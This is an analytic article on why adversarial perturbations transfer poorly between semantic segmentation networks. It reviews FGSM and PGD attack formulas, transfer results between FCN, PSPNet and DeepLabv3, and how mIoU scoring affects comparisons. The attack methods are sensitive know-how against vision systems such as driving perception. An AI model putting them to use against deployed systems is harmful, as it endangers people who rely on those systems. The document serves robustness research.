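# Why adversarial attacks transfer poorly between semantic segmentation models

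## What is a transfer attack on a segmentation model?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image, so that a photograph of a street becomes a map of road, car, pedestrian and sky. Engineers use neural networks for this in driving systems and medical imaging. Someone who can read a network's parameters can compute a faint pattern, called a perturbation, that ruins the label map when added to the image but leaves the picture looking unchanged to a person. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

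In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a network they hold, the source model, and then feeds the altered image to another network, the target model, whose parameters they cannot see. This works often enough on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, to be a security problem. Segmentation networks looked safer in earlier experiments, where perturbations transferred poorly between them. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reviews those experiments and argues that they overstated the difficulty.

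### From an image to a label for every pixel

A segmentation network takes an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and returns, for each pixel $i$, one score $z_{i,c}$ for every class $c$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_{i,c} = \frac{\exp(z_{i,c})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_{i,c'})}$$

A segmentation model outputs a probability distribution over the classes for each pixel, and the pixel's predicted label is the class with the highest probability. For a 500 × 500 image and 21 classes, the model outputs 250,000 distributions.

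Most segmentation networks are adapted from classifiers. A classifier shrinks the image layer by layer and ends in fully connected layers, which discard the spatial layout. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) pointed out that a fully connected layer is equivalent to a convolution (a set of weights that slides across its input) whose window covers the whole input. A classifier rewritten this way accepts an image of any size and produces a grid of predictions. For example, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, turns a 500 × 500 image into a 10 × 10 grid. Shelhamer and colleagues replaced the last layer with one that gives 21 class scores at each grid position, interpolated the grid to full resolution and trained the network on pixel labels. The result is the fully convolutional network, or FCN. The part it keeps from the classifier is called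 the backbone, which for the FCN is usually VGG, a plain stack of convolutions.

With one prediction every 32 pixels, the outlines are blurry. FCN-8s, the version that attack papers tend to use, adds scores from two earlier layers with finer grids, spaced at 16 and 8 pixels. This makes the shapes visibly sharper, though it raised the standard score only slightly, from 63.6 to 65.5 on a subset of PASCAL VOC 2011.

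Later networks keep the grid fine by a different route, dilated convolution, also called atrous convolution. Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, write it as

$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r \cdot k]\, w[k]$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ the filter and $r$ the rate. At $r = 1$ this is ordinary convolution. At $r = 2$ the filter reads every second position, so a 3 × 3 filter spans five positions a side with the same nine weights. A designer can therefore remove the downsampling from the last layers of a backbone and dilate the filters there to compensate. The output grid becomes denser, each filter still covers as much of the image as before, and the network needs no new parameters.

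DeepLabv3, the network in that paper, applies dilation again on top of the backbone. It runs one 1 × 1 convolution and three 3 × 3 convolutions, with dilation rates of 6, 12 and 18, in parallel on the same features, so that both small and large objects have a filter with roughly the right reach. At very large rates, most of a 3 × 3 filter's nine weights fall outside the feature map and the filter is reduced to its centre weight. Chen and colleagues therefore added a fifth branch that averages the features over the entire image.

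PSPNet, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, also has a dilated backbone, a ResNet (a deep classifier whose blocks add their input back to their output). Its distinguishing feature is pyramid pooling, which averages the backbone's features over the whole image and over each cell of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids, then attaches these averages to the local features before the network labels each pixel. Zhao and colleagues illustrated the need for this with a boat that an FCN had labelled as a car. The boat looked like a car, but cars are seldom found on rivers, and an FCN makes poor use of the surrounding scene. On ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes, pyramid pooling raised the score of a dilated ResNet-50 network from 37.2 to 41.7.

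In PSPNet and DeepLabv3, the image-wide average feeds into every label, so an attacker who changes any part of the picture can in principle affect the label of any pixel. In an FCN on VGG, each output depends only on a window about 404 pixels wide. The three networks also usually differ in several respects at once. Gu and colleagues, for instance, built PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on ResNets and FCN on VGG. If an attack transfers well from PSPNet to DeepLabv3 but poorly from PSPNet to FCN, the backbone, the dilation and the pooling could each explain the difference.

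### Budgets, FGSM and PGD

In attack papers, a perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that every colour value of every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$. For segmentation, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose a score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$, and the attacker gets the largest change by setting each entry of $\delta$ to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to match the sign of its weight. The score then moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. A 513 × 513 colour image has 789,507 input values, so with weights of size 0.001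 and a limit of 8/255 on each change, the score moves by about 25. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.03, because its terms mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for this reasoning to hold, and that linearity also explains why adversarial examples transfer between architectures.

The argument leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Take a loss $L$ that is high when the network $f$ is wrong about the true labels $Y$, compute its gradient with respect to the image, and move every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

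$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), Y)\big)$$

One big step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^t), Y)\big)\Big)$$

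The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each value to the range from $x - \epsilon$ to $x + \epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image. FGSM is the special case with one step and $\alpha = \epsilon$.

Gu and colleagues call this update BIM, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of transfer attacks on classifiers, calls it I-FGSM. BIM and I-FGSM start from the clean image, whereas Mądry and colleagues started PGD, which uses the same update, at random points inside the budget.

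Step size and step count also vary, and the effect of one depends on the other. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 under a budget of 16/255, so a value reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. Gu and colleagues use steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.03, so a value reaches the limit after three steps in the same direction. After that, another step changes the value only if its gradient has changed sign.

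### One label or a quarter of a million

An untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong answer) succeeds against a classifier as soon as the top class changes. For segmentation, Gu and colleagues state the goal as making the top class at every pixel $i$, from 1 to $H \times W$, differ from the true label $Y_i$. On a 513 × 513 image, one perturbation therefore has to meet 263,169 conditions, compared with one for a classifier.

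The loss follows the same pattern. It is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier, averaged over the pixels:

$$L(f(x), Y) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{HW} -\log p_{i,Y_i}$$

Here $p_{i,Y_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class at pixel $i$. (Shelhamer and colleagues trained their FCN on the sum over pixels instead of the average. For a sign-based attack on a single image the two are equivalent, because dividing a gradient by a positive constant leaves its sign alone.)

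Because of the averaging, a change to the input can have conflicting effects on different output pixels, a problem that a classifier attack never meets. Each input value receives one gradient, the average of its effects on all the output pixels that depend on it. Brightening a pixel might push part of a sofa towards "chair" but also make the wall behind it easier to recognise. The attack takes the sign of the net effect, so each step follows the larger influence at the expense of the other pixels. Every output pixel has the same weight in the average, however hard or easy it is to flip.

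Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that per-pixel prediction makes transfer significantly harder, since the perturbation has to damage local detail as well as the overall content of the image. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the goal alone. A classifier attack on one image either works or fails, whereas a segmentation attack can partly succeed. If it flips 60% of the labels on the target, it falls far short of its stated goal but still does a great deal of damage. Whether transfer is harder for segmentation therefore depends partly on how one scores partial success.

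### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model's architecture, parameters, gradients and outputs. PGD as written above is a white-box attack when $f$ is the target model.

A transfer attack uses the same formula, but $f$ is the source model, also called the surrogate, instead of the target, also called the victim. The attacker runs PGD on the source model and then gives the resulting image to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker has no access to the target's parameters or gradients and sends it no queries while computing the perturbation. Transferability is how much the perturbation still degrades the target's performance.

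Papers differ on what else the attacker may know. Mądry and colleagues allowed a transfer attacker to know the rough architecture of the target and its training data. Song and colleagues assume no information about the target or its training data, but then say that the attacker can build a surrogate closely resembling the target, which is hard to reconcile with knowing nothing about it. In experiments, the attacker tends to know a fair amount about everything except the target's weights. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained their source and target models on the same dataset, and some of their pairs share a backbone. The loss also needs the true label map $Y$. A benchmark supplies it, but an attacker outside a benchmark would have to guess it, most simply by using the source model's own prediction on the clean image.

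Researchers found by experiment that perturbations transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled classifiers with different layer counts or initial weights, and classifiers trained from scratch on a disjoint set of images. But the success rate can drop steeply from one network to another. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perturbations made with plain I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 classifier fooled that network on 99.6% of images, a VGG-16 on 36.5%, and a vision transformer (which uses attention instead of convolution) on 7.5%.

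An observation by Mądry and colleagues makes this drop less surprising, although they were not studying transfer. Using small digit and object classifiers, they restarted PGD many times on the same image and compared the resulting perturbations. The final losses were nearly identical, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90°. So many different perturbations can harm a source model about equally, and an attacker can't tell from its loss alone which of them would also harm another network.

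An attacker can instead query the target model and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs, which may be class scores (a score-based attack) or only the final labels (a decision-based attack). In *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) cut PSPNet's score on street scenes from 77.83% to 2.14% with 50 queries that returned only labels. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) also work from labels, but they alter only about 2 to 4% of the pixels in their tests and need several hundred queries per image.

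### Scoring the damage

The standard score for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class $c$, take the pixels that both the true map and the predicted map assign to $c$, and divide by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to $c$. In the notation of Shelhamer and colleagues, with $n_{jc}$ the number of pixels of true class $j$ that the network labels $c$, and $t_c$ the number of pixels truly of class $c$:

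$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{n_{cc}}{t_c + \sum_j n_{jc} - n_{cc}}$$

The mIoU is the unweighted average of the IoU over all classes. A lower mIoU under attack means a stronger attack. Some papers instead report relative mIoU, which is the mIoU under attack divided by the mIoU on clean images, to account for target models having different clean mIoUs.

The table uses an example image of 100 pixels, of which 20 show a cat and 80 show background. It gives a reasonable prediction on the clean image and the results of two invented attacks. The first attack scatters errors over both classes, while the second erases the cat from the prediction and leaves the background alone.

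| | Cat pixels labelled cat | Background pixels labelled cat | IoU, cat | IoU, background | mIoU | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 18 | 2 | 18/22 = 0.818 | 78/82 = 0.951 | 0.885 | 96% |
| Scattered errors | 4 | 10 | 4/30 = 0.133 | 70/96 = 0.729 | 0.431 | 74% |
| Cat erased | 0 | 0 | 0/20 = 0 | 80/100 = 0.800 | 0.400 | 80% |

The scattered attack reduces relative mIoU to 0.431/0.885, or about 49%, while leaving roughly three-quarters of the pixels correct. Erasing the cat gives a lower mIoU despite causing fewer errors (20, compared with 26 for the scattered attack), because mIoU weights every class equally, while the attack loss weights every pixel equally. Running PGD on the averaged loss therefore optimises something slightly different from the reported score.

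Nearly all experiments on transfer use one or both of two datasets. PASCAL VOC 2012 consists of everyday photographs with labels for 20 object classes, such as cat, sofa and bicycle, plus a background class for everything else. The total is given as 21 classes when the background is included.

Cityscapes consists of street scenes, and its benchmark scores predictions on 19 classes. Road, building, vegetation and sky are separate classes, and there is no catch-all background class.

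On VOC, a network can have a very low mIoU while still labeling most pixels correctly. Shelhamer and colleagues put background at about three-quarters of their PASCAL labels. If an attack made a network label every pixel as background, about 75% of the pixels would still be correct, but the IoU would be about 0.75 for background and zero for the other 20 classes, giving an mIoU of roughly 3.6%.

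## How well do attacks transfer, and is the gap with image classification real?

The view that segmentation attacks transfer poorly goes back to a few experiments from 2017 and 2018. The earliest appeared in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017). Later papers cite these experiments as evidence of weak transfer, although Xie and colleagues presented successful transfer as one of their main results. The attacks transferred well between some pairs of networks and poorly between others.

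### The first measurements

Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), assigns a wrong label to every object pixel and pushes the network towards it. The wrong labels come from a random permutation of the classes, a new one for each image, so all the dog pixels in a photograph might have "train" as their goal. Write $z_{i,c}$ for the score of class $c$ at pixel $i$ before the softmax, $Y_i$ for the true label and $Y'_i$ for the assigned wrong one. The attack then lowers

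$$\sum_i \big( z_{i,Y_i} - z_{i,Y'_i} \big)$$

At each step, the attack scales the gradient so that the largest entry shifts a colour value by half a level on the 256-level scale. It stops when every targeted pixel is mislabelled, or after 200 steps. On an FCN with a VGG backbone, it took 54 steps on average.

Xie and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between networks with the same architecture but different training data, between architectures, and between tasks. The table gives mIoU on 736 PASCAL VOC images for the first two cases. FCN-VGG-B has the same architecture as FCN-VGG but was trained on 10,582 images instead of 9,610. DeepLab is a predecessor of DeepLabv3.

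| Perturbation from | FCN-AlexNet | FCN-VGG | FCN-VGG-B | DeepLab-VGG | DeepLab-ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN-AlexNet | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN-VGG | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Sum of both | 4.83 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

A perturbation from FCN-VGG lowers the retrained copy's score from 67 to 16. It lowers DeepLab-VGG's score by about 25 points and DeepLab-ResNet101's by only two. Xie and colleagues called the DeepLab-VGG result an exception to the rule that transfer between architectures is weak. In hindsight, it is the most informative result in the table, because DeepLab-VGG is the only target that has a different design from the source but the same backbone.

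Their cross-task results fit the same account. An object detector draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels, but it can also use a VGG backbone. On a separate set of 687 images, a perturbation from such a detector lowered FCN-VGG's score from 54.87 to 43.06, while one from FCN-AlexNet lowered it only to 54.08. In this comparison, sharing a backbone mattered far more for transfer than sharing a task.

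Xie and colleagues also found that adding perturbations together improved transfer. They reasoned that a perturbation made on network A hardly changes the output of network B, so the sum of one made on A and one made on B should damage both. The last row shows that it does. In segmentation, the benefit is smaller against a network used to make neither perturbation, with DeepLab-ResNet101 dropping by a further 0.7 points. The best result came from a detector on ResNet-101, tested on 110 images. Its score fell from 80.20 to 64.52 under the sum of four perturbations, compared with 73.86 under the most damaging of the four alone. Shuffling the rows and columns of a summed perturbation removed nearly all of its effect, so size alone doesn't explain the damage. But the sums were larger than the single perturbations and were not scaled down to match, so the comparison slightly favors the sums.

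Perturbation size matters for every result in the table. DAG has no fixed budget and stops once it succeeds against the source model. It also keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries, where PGD takes only their signs, so most colour values barely change. The perturbations from FCN-VGG had a root-mean-square strength of 0.0029 per pixel, taken over the three colour channels. A perturbation that used the full 8/255 on every value would measure 0.054, nearly nineteen times as much. PGD does not use its full budget everywhere, but it comes much closer than DAG. DeepLab-ResNet101 therefore lost its two points to a very faint perturbation, which gives little evidence of what an attacker could do with the budgets that later papers allow.

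### Same backbone, different network

A cleaner test comes from Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, who ran plain PGD as a baseline for their own method. They built PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and attacked each of the four networks with perturbations from each, using 20 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. These are the mIoU scores on PASCAL VOC 2012:

| Source model | PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabv3-Res50 | DeepLabv3-Res101 |
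|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.55 | 79.11 | 78.17 | 80.55 |
| PSPNet-Res50 | 4.60 | 36.91 | 5.05 | 38.59 |
| PSPNet-Res101 | 31.67 | 2.88 | 31.18 | 5.42 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50 | 4.04 | 32.49 | 3.72 | 33.81 |
| DeepLabv3-Res101 | 31.23 | 4.84 | 30.67 | 3.48 |

A perturbation from PSPNet-Res50 leaves PSPNet-Res101 with 36.91 of its 79.11 points but cuts DeepLabv3-Res50 to 5.05, almost as low as the source model. The same pattern holds in every row. On average, a white-box attack leaves 3.7 points. Switching between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 while keeping the backbone raises that to 4.8, whereas switching only the backbone raises it to 33.3 and switching both raises it to 33.4. The part of the network on top of the backbone, such as PSPNet's pyramid pooling or DeepLabv3's parallel dilated filters, therefore makes almost no difference to transfer here.

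"The same backbone" has to mean the same depth here, because attacks transfer less well even between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which belong to one family and are built from the same kind of block. Transfer is weaker still to a backbone from another family. Gu and colleagues, who used almost the same budget, found that a plain attack computed on PSPNet-Res50 left DeepLabv3-Res50 with 8% of its clean score, PSPNet-Res101 with 47% and an FCN on VGG-16 with 64%.

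The near-perfect transfer between networks on ResNet-50 may come from shared starting weights rather than a shared design. Two segmentation networks that start from the same trained ResNet-50 classifier may still have very similar filters after training. If so, an attacker with access to one network has a good approximation of most of the other, and the attack is close to white-box. The matrix cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

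### Networks that share less

In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) trained three networks with the same dilated ResNet architecture but different starting weights. They attacked the networks on Cityscapes with two methods, DAG and Houdini. The perturbations reached their goal on at least 96% of the pixels on the source model but hardly ever on the other two networks. As a control, the researchers trained classifiers on the same architectures and reported that attacks transferred well between them. They concluded that the low transfer was due to segmentation itself rather than any particular architecture.

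That is the strongest early evidence for a real gap, and the control is a good idea that later papers seldom repeat. However, Xiao and colleagues had the unusual goal of turning the label map of a street into a picture of Hello Kitty. If a perturbation scrambled the second network's labels without producing that picture, the attack counted as a failure, even though the label map would be useless for driving. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the drop from 67 to 16 that Xie and colleagues measured between two copies of FCN-VGG, where any wrong label counted. It suggests that a shared architecture alone may not be enough for strong transfer. An untargeted attack on networks with the same architecture but separate starting weights would settle whether it is.

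A recent study from remote sensing provides a much larger transfer matrix. In Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, the task is to compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place, find the areas that changed, and label the land cover there before and after. Yu and colleagues attacked six such networks on four datasets with PGD, perturbing both images, and defined success as the relative loss of an F-score:

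$$\text{success} = \frac{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{adv}}}{F_{\text{clean}}}$$

where the F-score gives credit for a changed pixel only if the network both detects the change and names the right class. Mean success was 88.11% on the source model and 4.43% on the other networks. To put 4.43% in proportion, shifting the images at random by at most one pixel, with no attack at all, cost the same networks about 2%.

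The exceptions again involve related backbones. BGSNet and CPGNet, which have the same transformer encoder, show the highest transfer in the matrix, 26.59% in one direction and 12.76% in the other. Without that pair, the average falls to 3.3%. Yu and colleagues call this only an association, since they did not measure how similar the networks' features or gradients were. Even 26.59% is far below the near-total transfer between PSPNet and DeepLabv3, so a shared encoder does not guarantee high transfer when the rest of the network and the training differ enough.

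These attacks involved a different task and score, and their budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. DAG's perturbations are also faint. When perturbations are weak, networks with unrelated backbones lose a few percent of their score. When Jia and colleagues attacked networks across backbones at 8/255, the networks lost between 52% and 61% of their score. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the budget alone, but small perturbations probably explain some of the transfer failures reported in the literature.

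### Plain attacks on classifiers transfer badly too

A gap exists only if classification attacks transfer well, and the basic iterative attack, I-FGSM, does not. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, its perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images, MobileNet-v2 on 33.6%, Inception-v3 on 17.7%, and four transformer-based classifiers on between 7.5% and 15.7%. The average over all seven targets is under 20%, even though the perturbation budget of 16/255 is twice what is usual for segmentation. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to overfitting to the source model.

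These figures can't be compared directly with those for segmentation, because the percentages measure different things. The closest match is the step from a ResNet-50 to a VGG-16. The classifier attack fools VGG-16 on 36.5% of images, while the attack by Gu and colleagues from PSPNet-Res50 removes about 36% of the mIoU of an FCN on VGG-16, with half the budget. This doesn't show that segmentation attacks transfer better, and comparing such percentages doesn't support the usual claim that they transfer worse either.

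Average transfer scores also depend on which pairs of models are tested. In the matrix by Jia and colleagues, the hardest transfer is between two depths of ResNet. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has no pair that close, because every target belongs to a different family from the source. The two studies' averages therefore could not be compared even if their scores had the same meaning.

### Why a success rate is not an mIoU

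A classifier attack's success rate is the percentage of images that get a wrong label, so 36.5% means 365 of the benchmark's 1,000 images. Segmentation has no equivalent count because a label map can be partly wrong. If success required every pixel to be wrong, almost no attack would succeed, and if one wrong pixel were enough, nearly every clean image would already count as a success.

One could try to convert mIoU into the share of pixels that are wrong, but the same mIoU fits very different shares. Take a simplified version of PASCAL VOC in which background covers 75% of the pixels, 20 object classes split the rest equally, and the network is perfect on clean images. Suppose that an attack turns 65% of the object pixels into background and leaves everything else alone. Each object class then has an IoU of 0.35. Background keeps all its own pixels and gains some false ones, for an IoU of

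$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.65 \times 0.25} \approx 0.82$$

and the mIoU is $(20 \times 0.35 + 0.82)/21 \approx 37\%$. Only 16% of the pixels are wrong.

Now suppose that a different attack leaves the objects correctly labeled and scatters object labels evenly over 57% of the background. Each object class keeps its true 1.25% of the pixels but gains another 2.14% from the background, so its IoU is $1.25/3.39 \approx 0.37$. Background has an IoU of 0.43. The mIoU is again 37%, but now 43% of the pixels are wrong. PSPNet-Res101 scored about 37% under the perturbation from PSPNet-Res50, and we can't tell from that score whether the attack flipped a sixth of the labels or more than two-fifths.

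Partial transfer also affects the two scores differently. Suppose a perturbation transfers at half strength, lowering the target model's confidence without changing its strongest predictions. A segmentation model is always unsure about some pixels, typically along the outlines of objects, and the weakened perturbation is enough to change their labels, so the score drops on almost every image. In classification, the same perturbation succeeds only on images the classifier was already unsure about and counts as a complete failure on the rest.

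ImageNet's labels also make classifiers easier to fool. The dataset, used in most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, including over a hundred dog breeds, so there is often a wrong class very similar to the right one. A perturbation that makes a classifier mistake one terrier breed for another counts as a full success, but this confusion can't occur in a VOC label map, which has a single class for dogs.

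A fair comparison would use the same images, backbones and budget for both tasks, and would report how much each perturbation lowers the target model's score relative to the source model's. None of the papers in this group makes that comparison in full. Gu and colleagues used the same budget and step size to attack VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers and the segmentation networks built on those backbones. But they tested the classifiers on ImageNet and measured accuracy, while they tested the segmentation networks on VOC and Cityscapes and measured mIoU. The control classifiers of Xiao and colleagues are closer to a fair comparison in design, but they accompany an attack with a very demanding goal.

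### Which form of the claim survives

The evidence does not support the general claim that segmentation attacks transfer less well than classification attacks. Plain PGD transfers almost perfectly between segmentation networks with the same ResNet backbone. It is much less effective across different backbones, but I-FGSM also becomes much less effective between classifier families, and there is no common scale for comparing the two drops.

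Momentum, the most widely used technique for improving transfer, helps somewhat less in segmentation than in classification. It makes each step of an attack follow a running average of past gradients. The two fields score attacks differently, but a rough comparison is possible using the share of the gap between the transferred attack and the white-box attack that momentum closes. In the classification benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, against a white-box rate of 99.6%, which closed about a third of the gap. On Inception-v3 it closed about a quarter. In segmentation, Jia and colleagues added momentum to an attack on PSPNet-Res50 on VOC. This lowered the mIoU of PSPNet-Res101 from 36.91 to 29.71 and that of DeepLabv3-Res101 from 38.59 to 32.63, closing 22% and 18% of the gap in relative mIoU.

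Classification and segmentation differ greatly in how well the strongest attacks tested on each transfer. The most transferable attack in the classification benchmark, OPS, combines image transformations with random perturbations when computing gradients. At a budget of 16/255, it fools all three convolutional targets on more than 98% of images, so the gap across those backbones has practically closed for classifiers. On segmentation models, Jia and colleagues tried three older techniques, from 2018 and 2019, at half that budget. On VOC, none of them brought a target with the other ResNet backbone below 29 points. On Cityscapes, the targets fell further, PSPNet-Res101 to between 14 and 17 of its 76 points and DeepLabv3-Res101 to about 22, but the source model fell to about 1, so a gap remained there too. Segmentation attacks therefore weaken sharply when the backbone changes, and at least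 on VOC, techniques borrowed from classification have so far recovered less of the loss than they have for classifiers. This second conclusion is provisional until someone tests the strongest classification attacks on segmentation networks in the same way.

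## Do perturbations overfit the source model, or does image scale stop them?

Segmentation attacks become much less effective when the backbone changes, even from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-101. Gu and colleagues, who ran the first systematic study of transfer between segmentation networks, attributed this to overfitting and image scale. An attack overfits when it runs for so many steps that it adapts to details of the source model that other networks don't share. Scale matters because a network responds to objects according to their size in pixels, and perturbations may work only at the size for which the attacker made them. Gu and colleagues proposed dynamic scaling, which resizes the image at random in every attack step. It greatly improved transfer in their experiments, but their explanation of why it works has weaker support.

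### How a perturbation overfits

A perturbation can overfit its source model, much as a network trained for too long on too few images improves on those images and gets worse on new ones. The perturbation's pixel values correspond to the network's weights, the source model to the training images, and the target models to the test images. Early steps find changes that harm many networks. Later steps keep raising the loss on the source model, but increasingly by exploiting quirks of that one network. Because the perturbation's size is capped, these steps can overwrite changes that would have worked on other models. When this happens, the damage to other models grows at first and shrinks later.

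Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) found an early hint of overfitting in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked DeepLab v2, the predecessor of DeepLabv3, on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255. After one FGSM step, DeepLab v2 kept 37.7% of its clean score and FCN-8s on VGG kept 65.8%. After ten smaller steps on the same loss, DeepLab v2 kept 18.6% and FCN-8s kept 86.0%, so iterating strengthened the attack on the source model but weakened it on the other network.

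Some of FGSM's better transfer may come from its stronger perturbations, so the comparison isn't clean evidence of overfitting. FGSM moves every colour value by the full budget, while the iterative attack, PGD, does not. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports signal-to-noise ratios for its own VOC experiments which imply that FGSM perturbations are about three times as strong as PGD perturbations under the same budget.

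### Five steps or ten thousand

Gu and colleagues instead kept the attack the same and varied only its length, with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They first attacked the classifiers VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on 10,000 ImageNet images, then measured the accuracy of other classifiers on the attacked images.

The perturbations hardly transferred after two steps. Transfer was about the best at ten or twenty steps, the usual choices in the literature, and was poor again by 100 steps. The decline was steeper for perturbations from ResNets than for those from VGG networks. GoogLeNet, a classifier whose blocks have several parallel paths but no skip connections, fell in between.

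In segmentation, the backbone made an even larger difference. Perturbations from PSPNet-Res50 began to transfer less well after about five steps, and those from PSPNet-Res101 and DeepLabv3-Res50 declined just as rapidly. With FCN-8s on VGG-16 as the source, Gu et al. found no decline, even after 10,000 steps. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the perturbations that didn't overfit came from the larger network. The FCN on VGG-16 used by He et al. has 134.5 million parameters, while their DeepLabv3 on ResNet-50 has 23.5 million.

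Perturbations from the FCN still transferred imperfectly, so something other than overfitting must limit transfer here. After 1,000 steps, the FCN scored 0.69 on VOC, but PSPNet-Res50 still scored 29.79, down from 78.55, and DeepLabv3-Res101 scored 41.19, down from 80.55.

The finding about ResNets deserves some caution. Jia and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps on PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks whose clean scores match those of Gu and colleagues to two decimal places, so they were probably the same trained networks. If overfitting sets in hard after five steps, 20 steps should transfer clearly worse. These are the mIoU scores on VOC:

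| Source model | Target model | Gu and colleagues, 5 steps | Jia and colleagues, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | 37.06 | 36.91 |
| PSPNet-Res50 | DeepLabv3-Res101 | 38.98 | 38.59 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | 22.01 | 32.49 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50 | DeepLabv3-Res101 | 22.58 | 33.81 |

The DeepLabv3 rows fit the prediction, with the longer attack leaving about ten more points. In the PSPNet rows, however, the two attacks are almost equally strong. Jia and colleagues used slightly smaller steps (2/255 instead of 0.01), which may explain some of this. Even so, either the decline from PSPNet-Res50 is mild until well past step 20, or implementation differences are as large as the effect.

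Another check comes from He and colleagues, who used ten steps for every source. PGD perturbations from an FCN on VGG-16 removed 74% of the mIoU of DeepLabv3-Res50, whereas those in the other direction removed only 13%. This would fit with perturbations overfitting quickly to ResNet sources but not to VGG sources. However, the FCN's perturbations were also about 40% stronger, judging by their signal-to-noise ratios, even though the budget was the same. Gu and colleagues, at their chosen step counts, found no such asymmetry for this pair. The FCN's perturbation removed 59% of DeepLabv3-Res50's score, and the reverse attack removed 62% of the FCN's.

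### Skip connections and averaged gradients

Gu and colleagues attribute the fast overfitting to the structure of ResNet blocks, in which a skip connection carries the input forward unchanged and a residual branch adds a learned correction. They suggest that a long attack increasingly exploits the residual branch, whose learned mapping is unlike anything in other networks. ResNets overfit the most of the classifiers, which is consistent with this explanation. But Gu and colleagues never removed the skip connections or changed how gradients pass through them, so their explanation, though plausible, rests on a correlation.

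The correlation is also harder to interpret in segmentation because every VGG network in the study was an FCN, and every ResNet network was a PSPNet or DeepLabv3. The VGG networks also lacked pyramid pooling and parallel dilated filters. Testing an FCN with a ResNet backbone, like the one Arnab and colleagues trained, would separate the effect of the backbone from that of the rest of the design.

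He and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they tested IAA, an attack that replaces the source model's residual connections with adjustable ones. On VOC, it transferred no better than PGD in most cases. From DeepLabv3-Res50 to DeepLabv3+ on ResNet-101, IAA left an mIoU of 53.79, compared with 42.32 for PGD, and against an FCN on VGG-16 the two attacks were within a point of each other. If residual connections were the main obstacle, IAA might have been expected to transfer better. But IAA also swaps the network's activation functions for smoother ones and chooses its settings by a search with a different objective, so these results don't refute the explanation.

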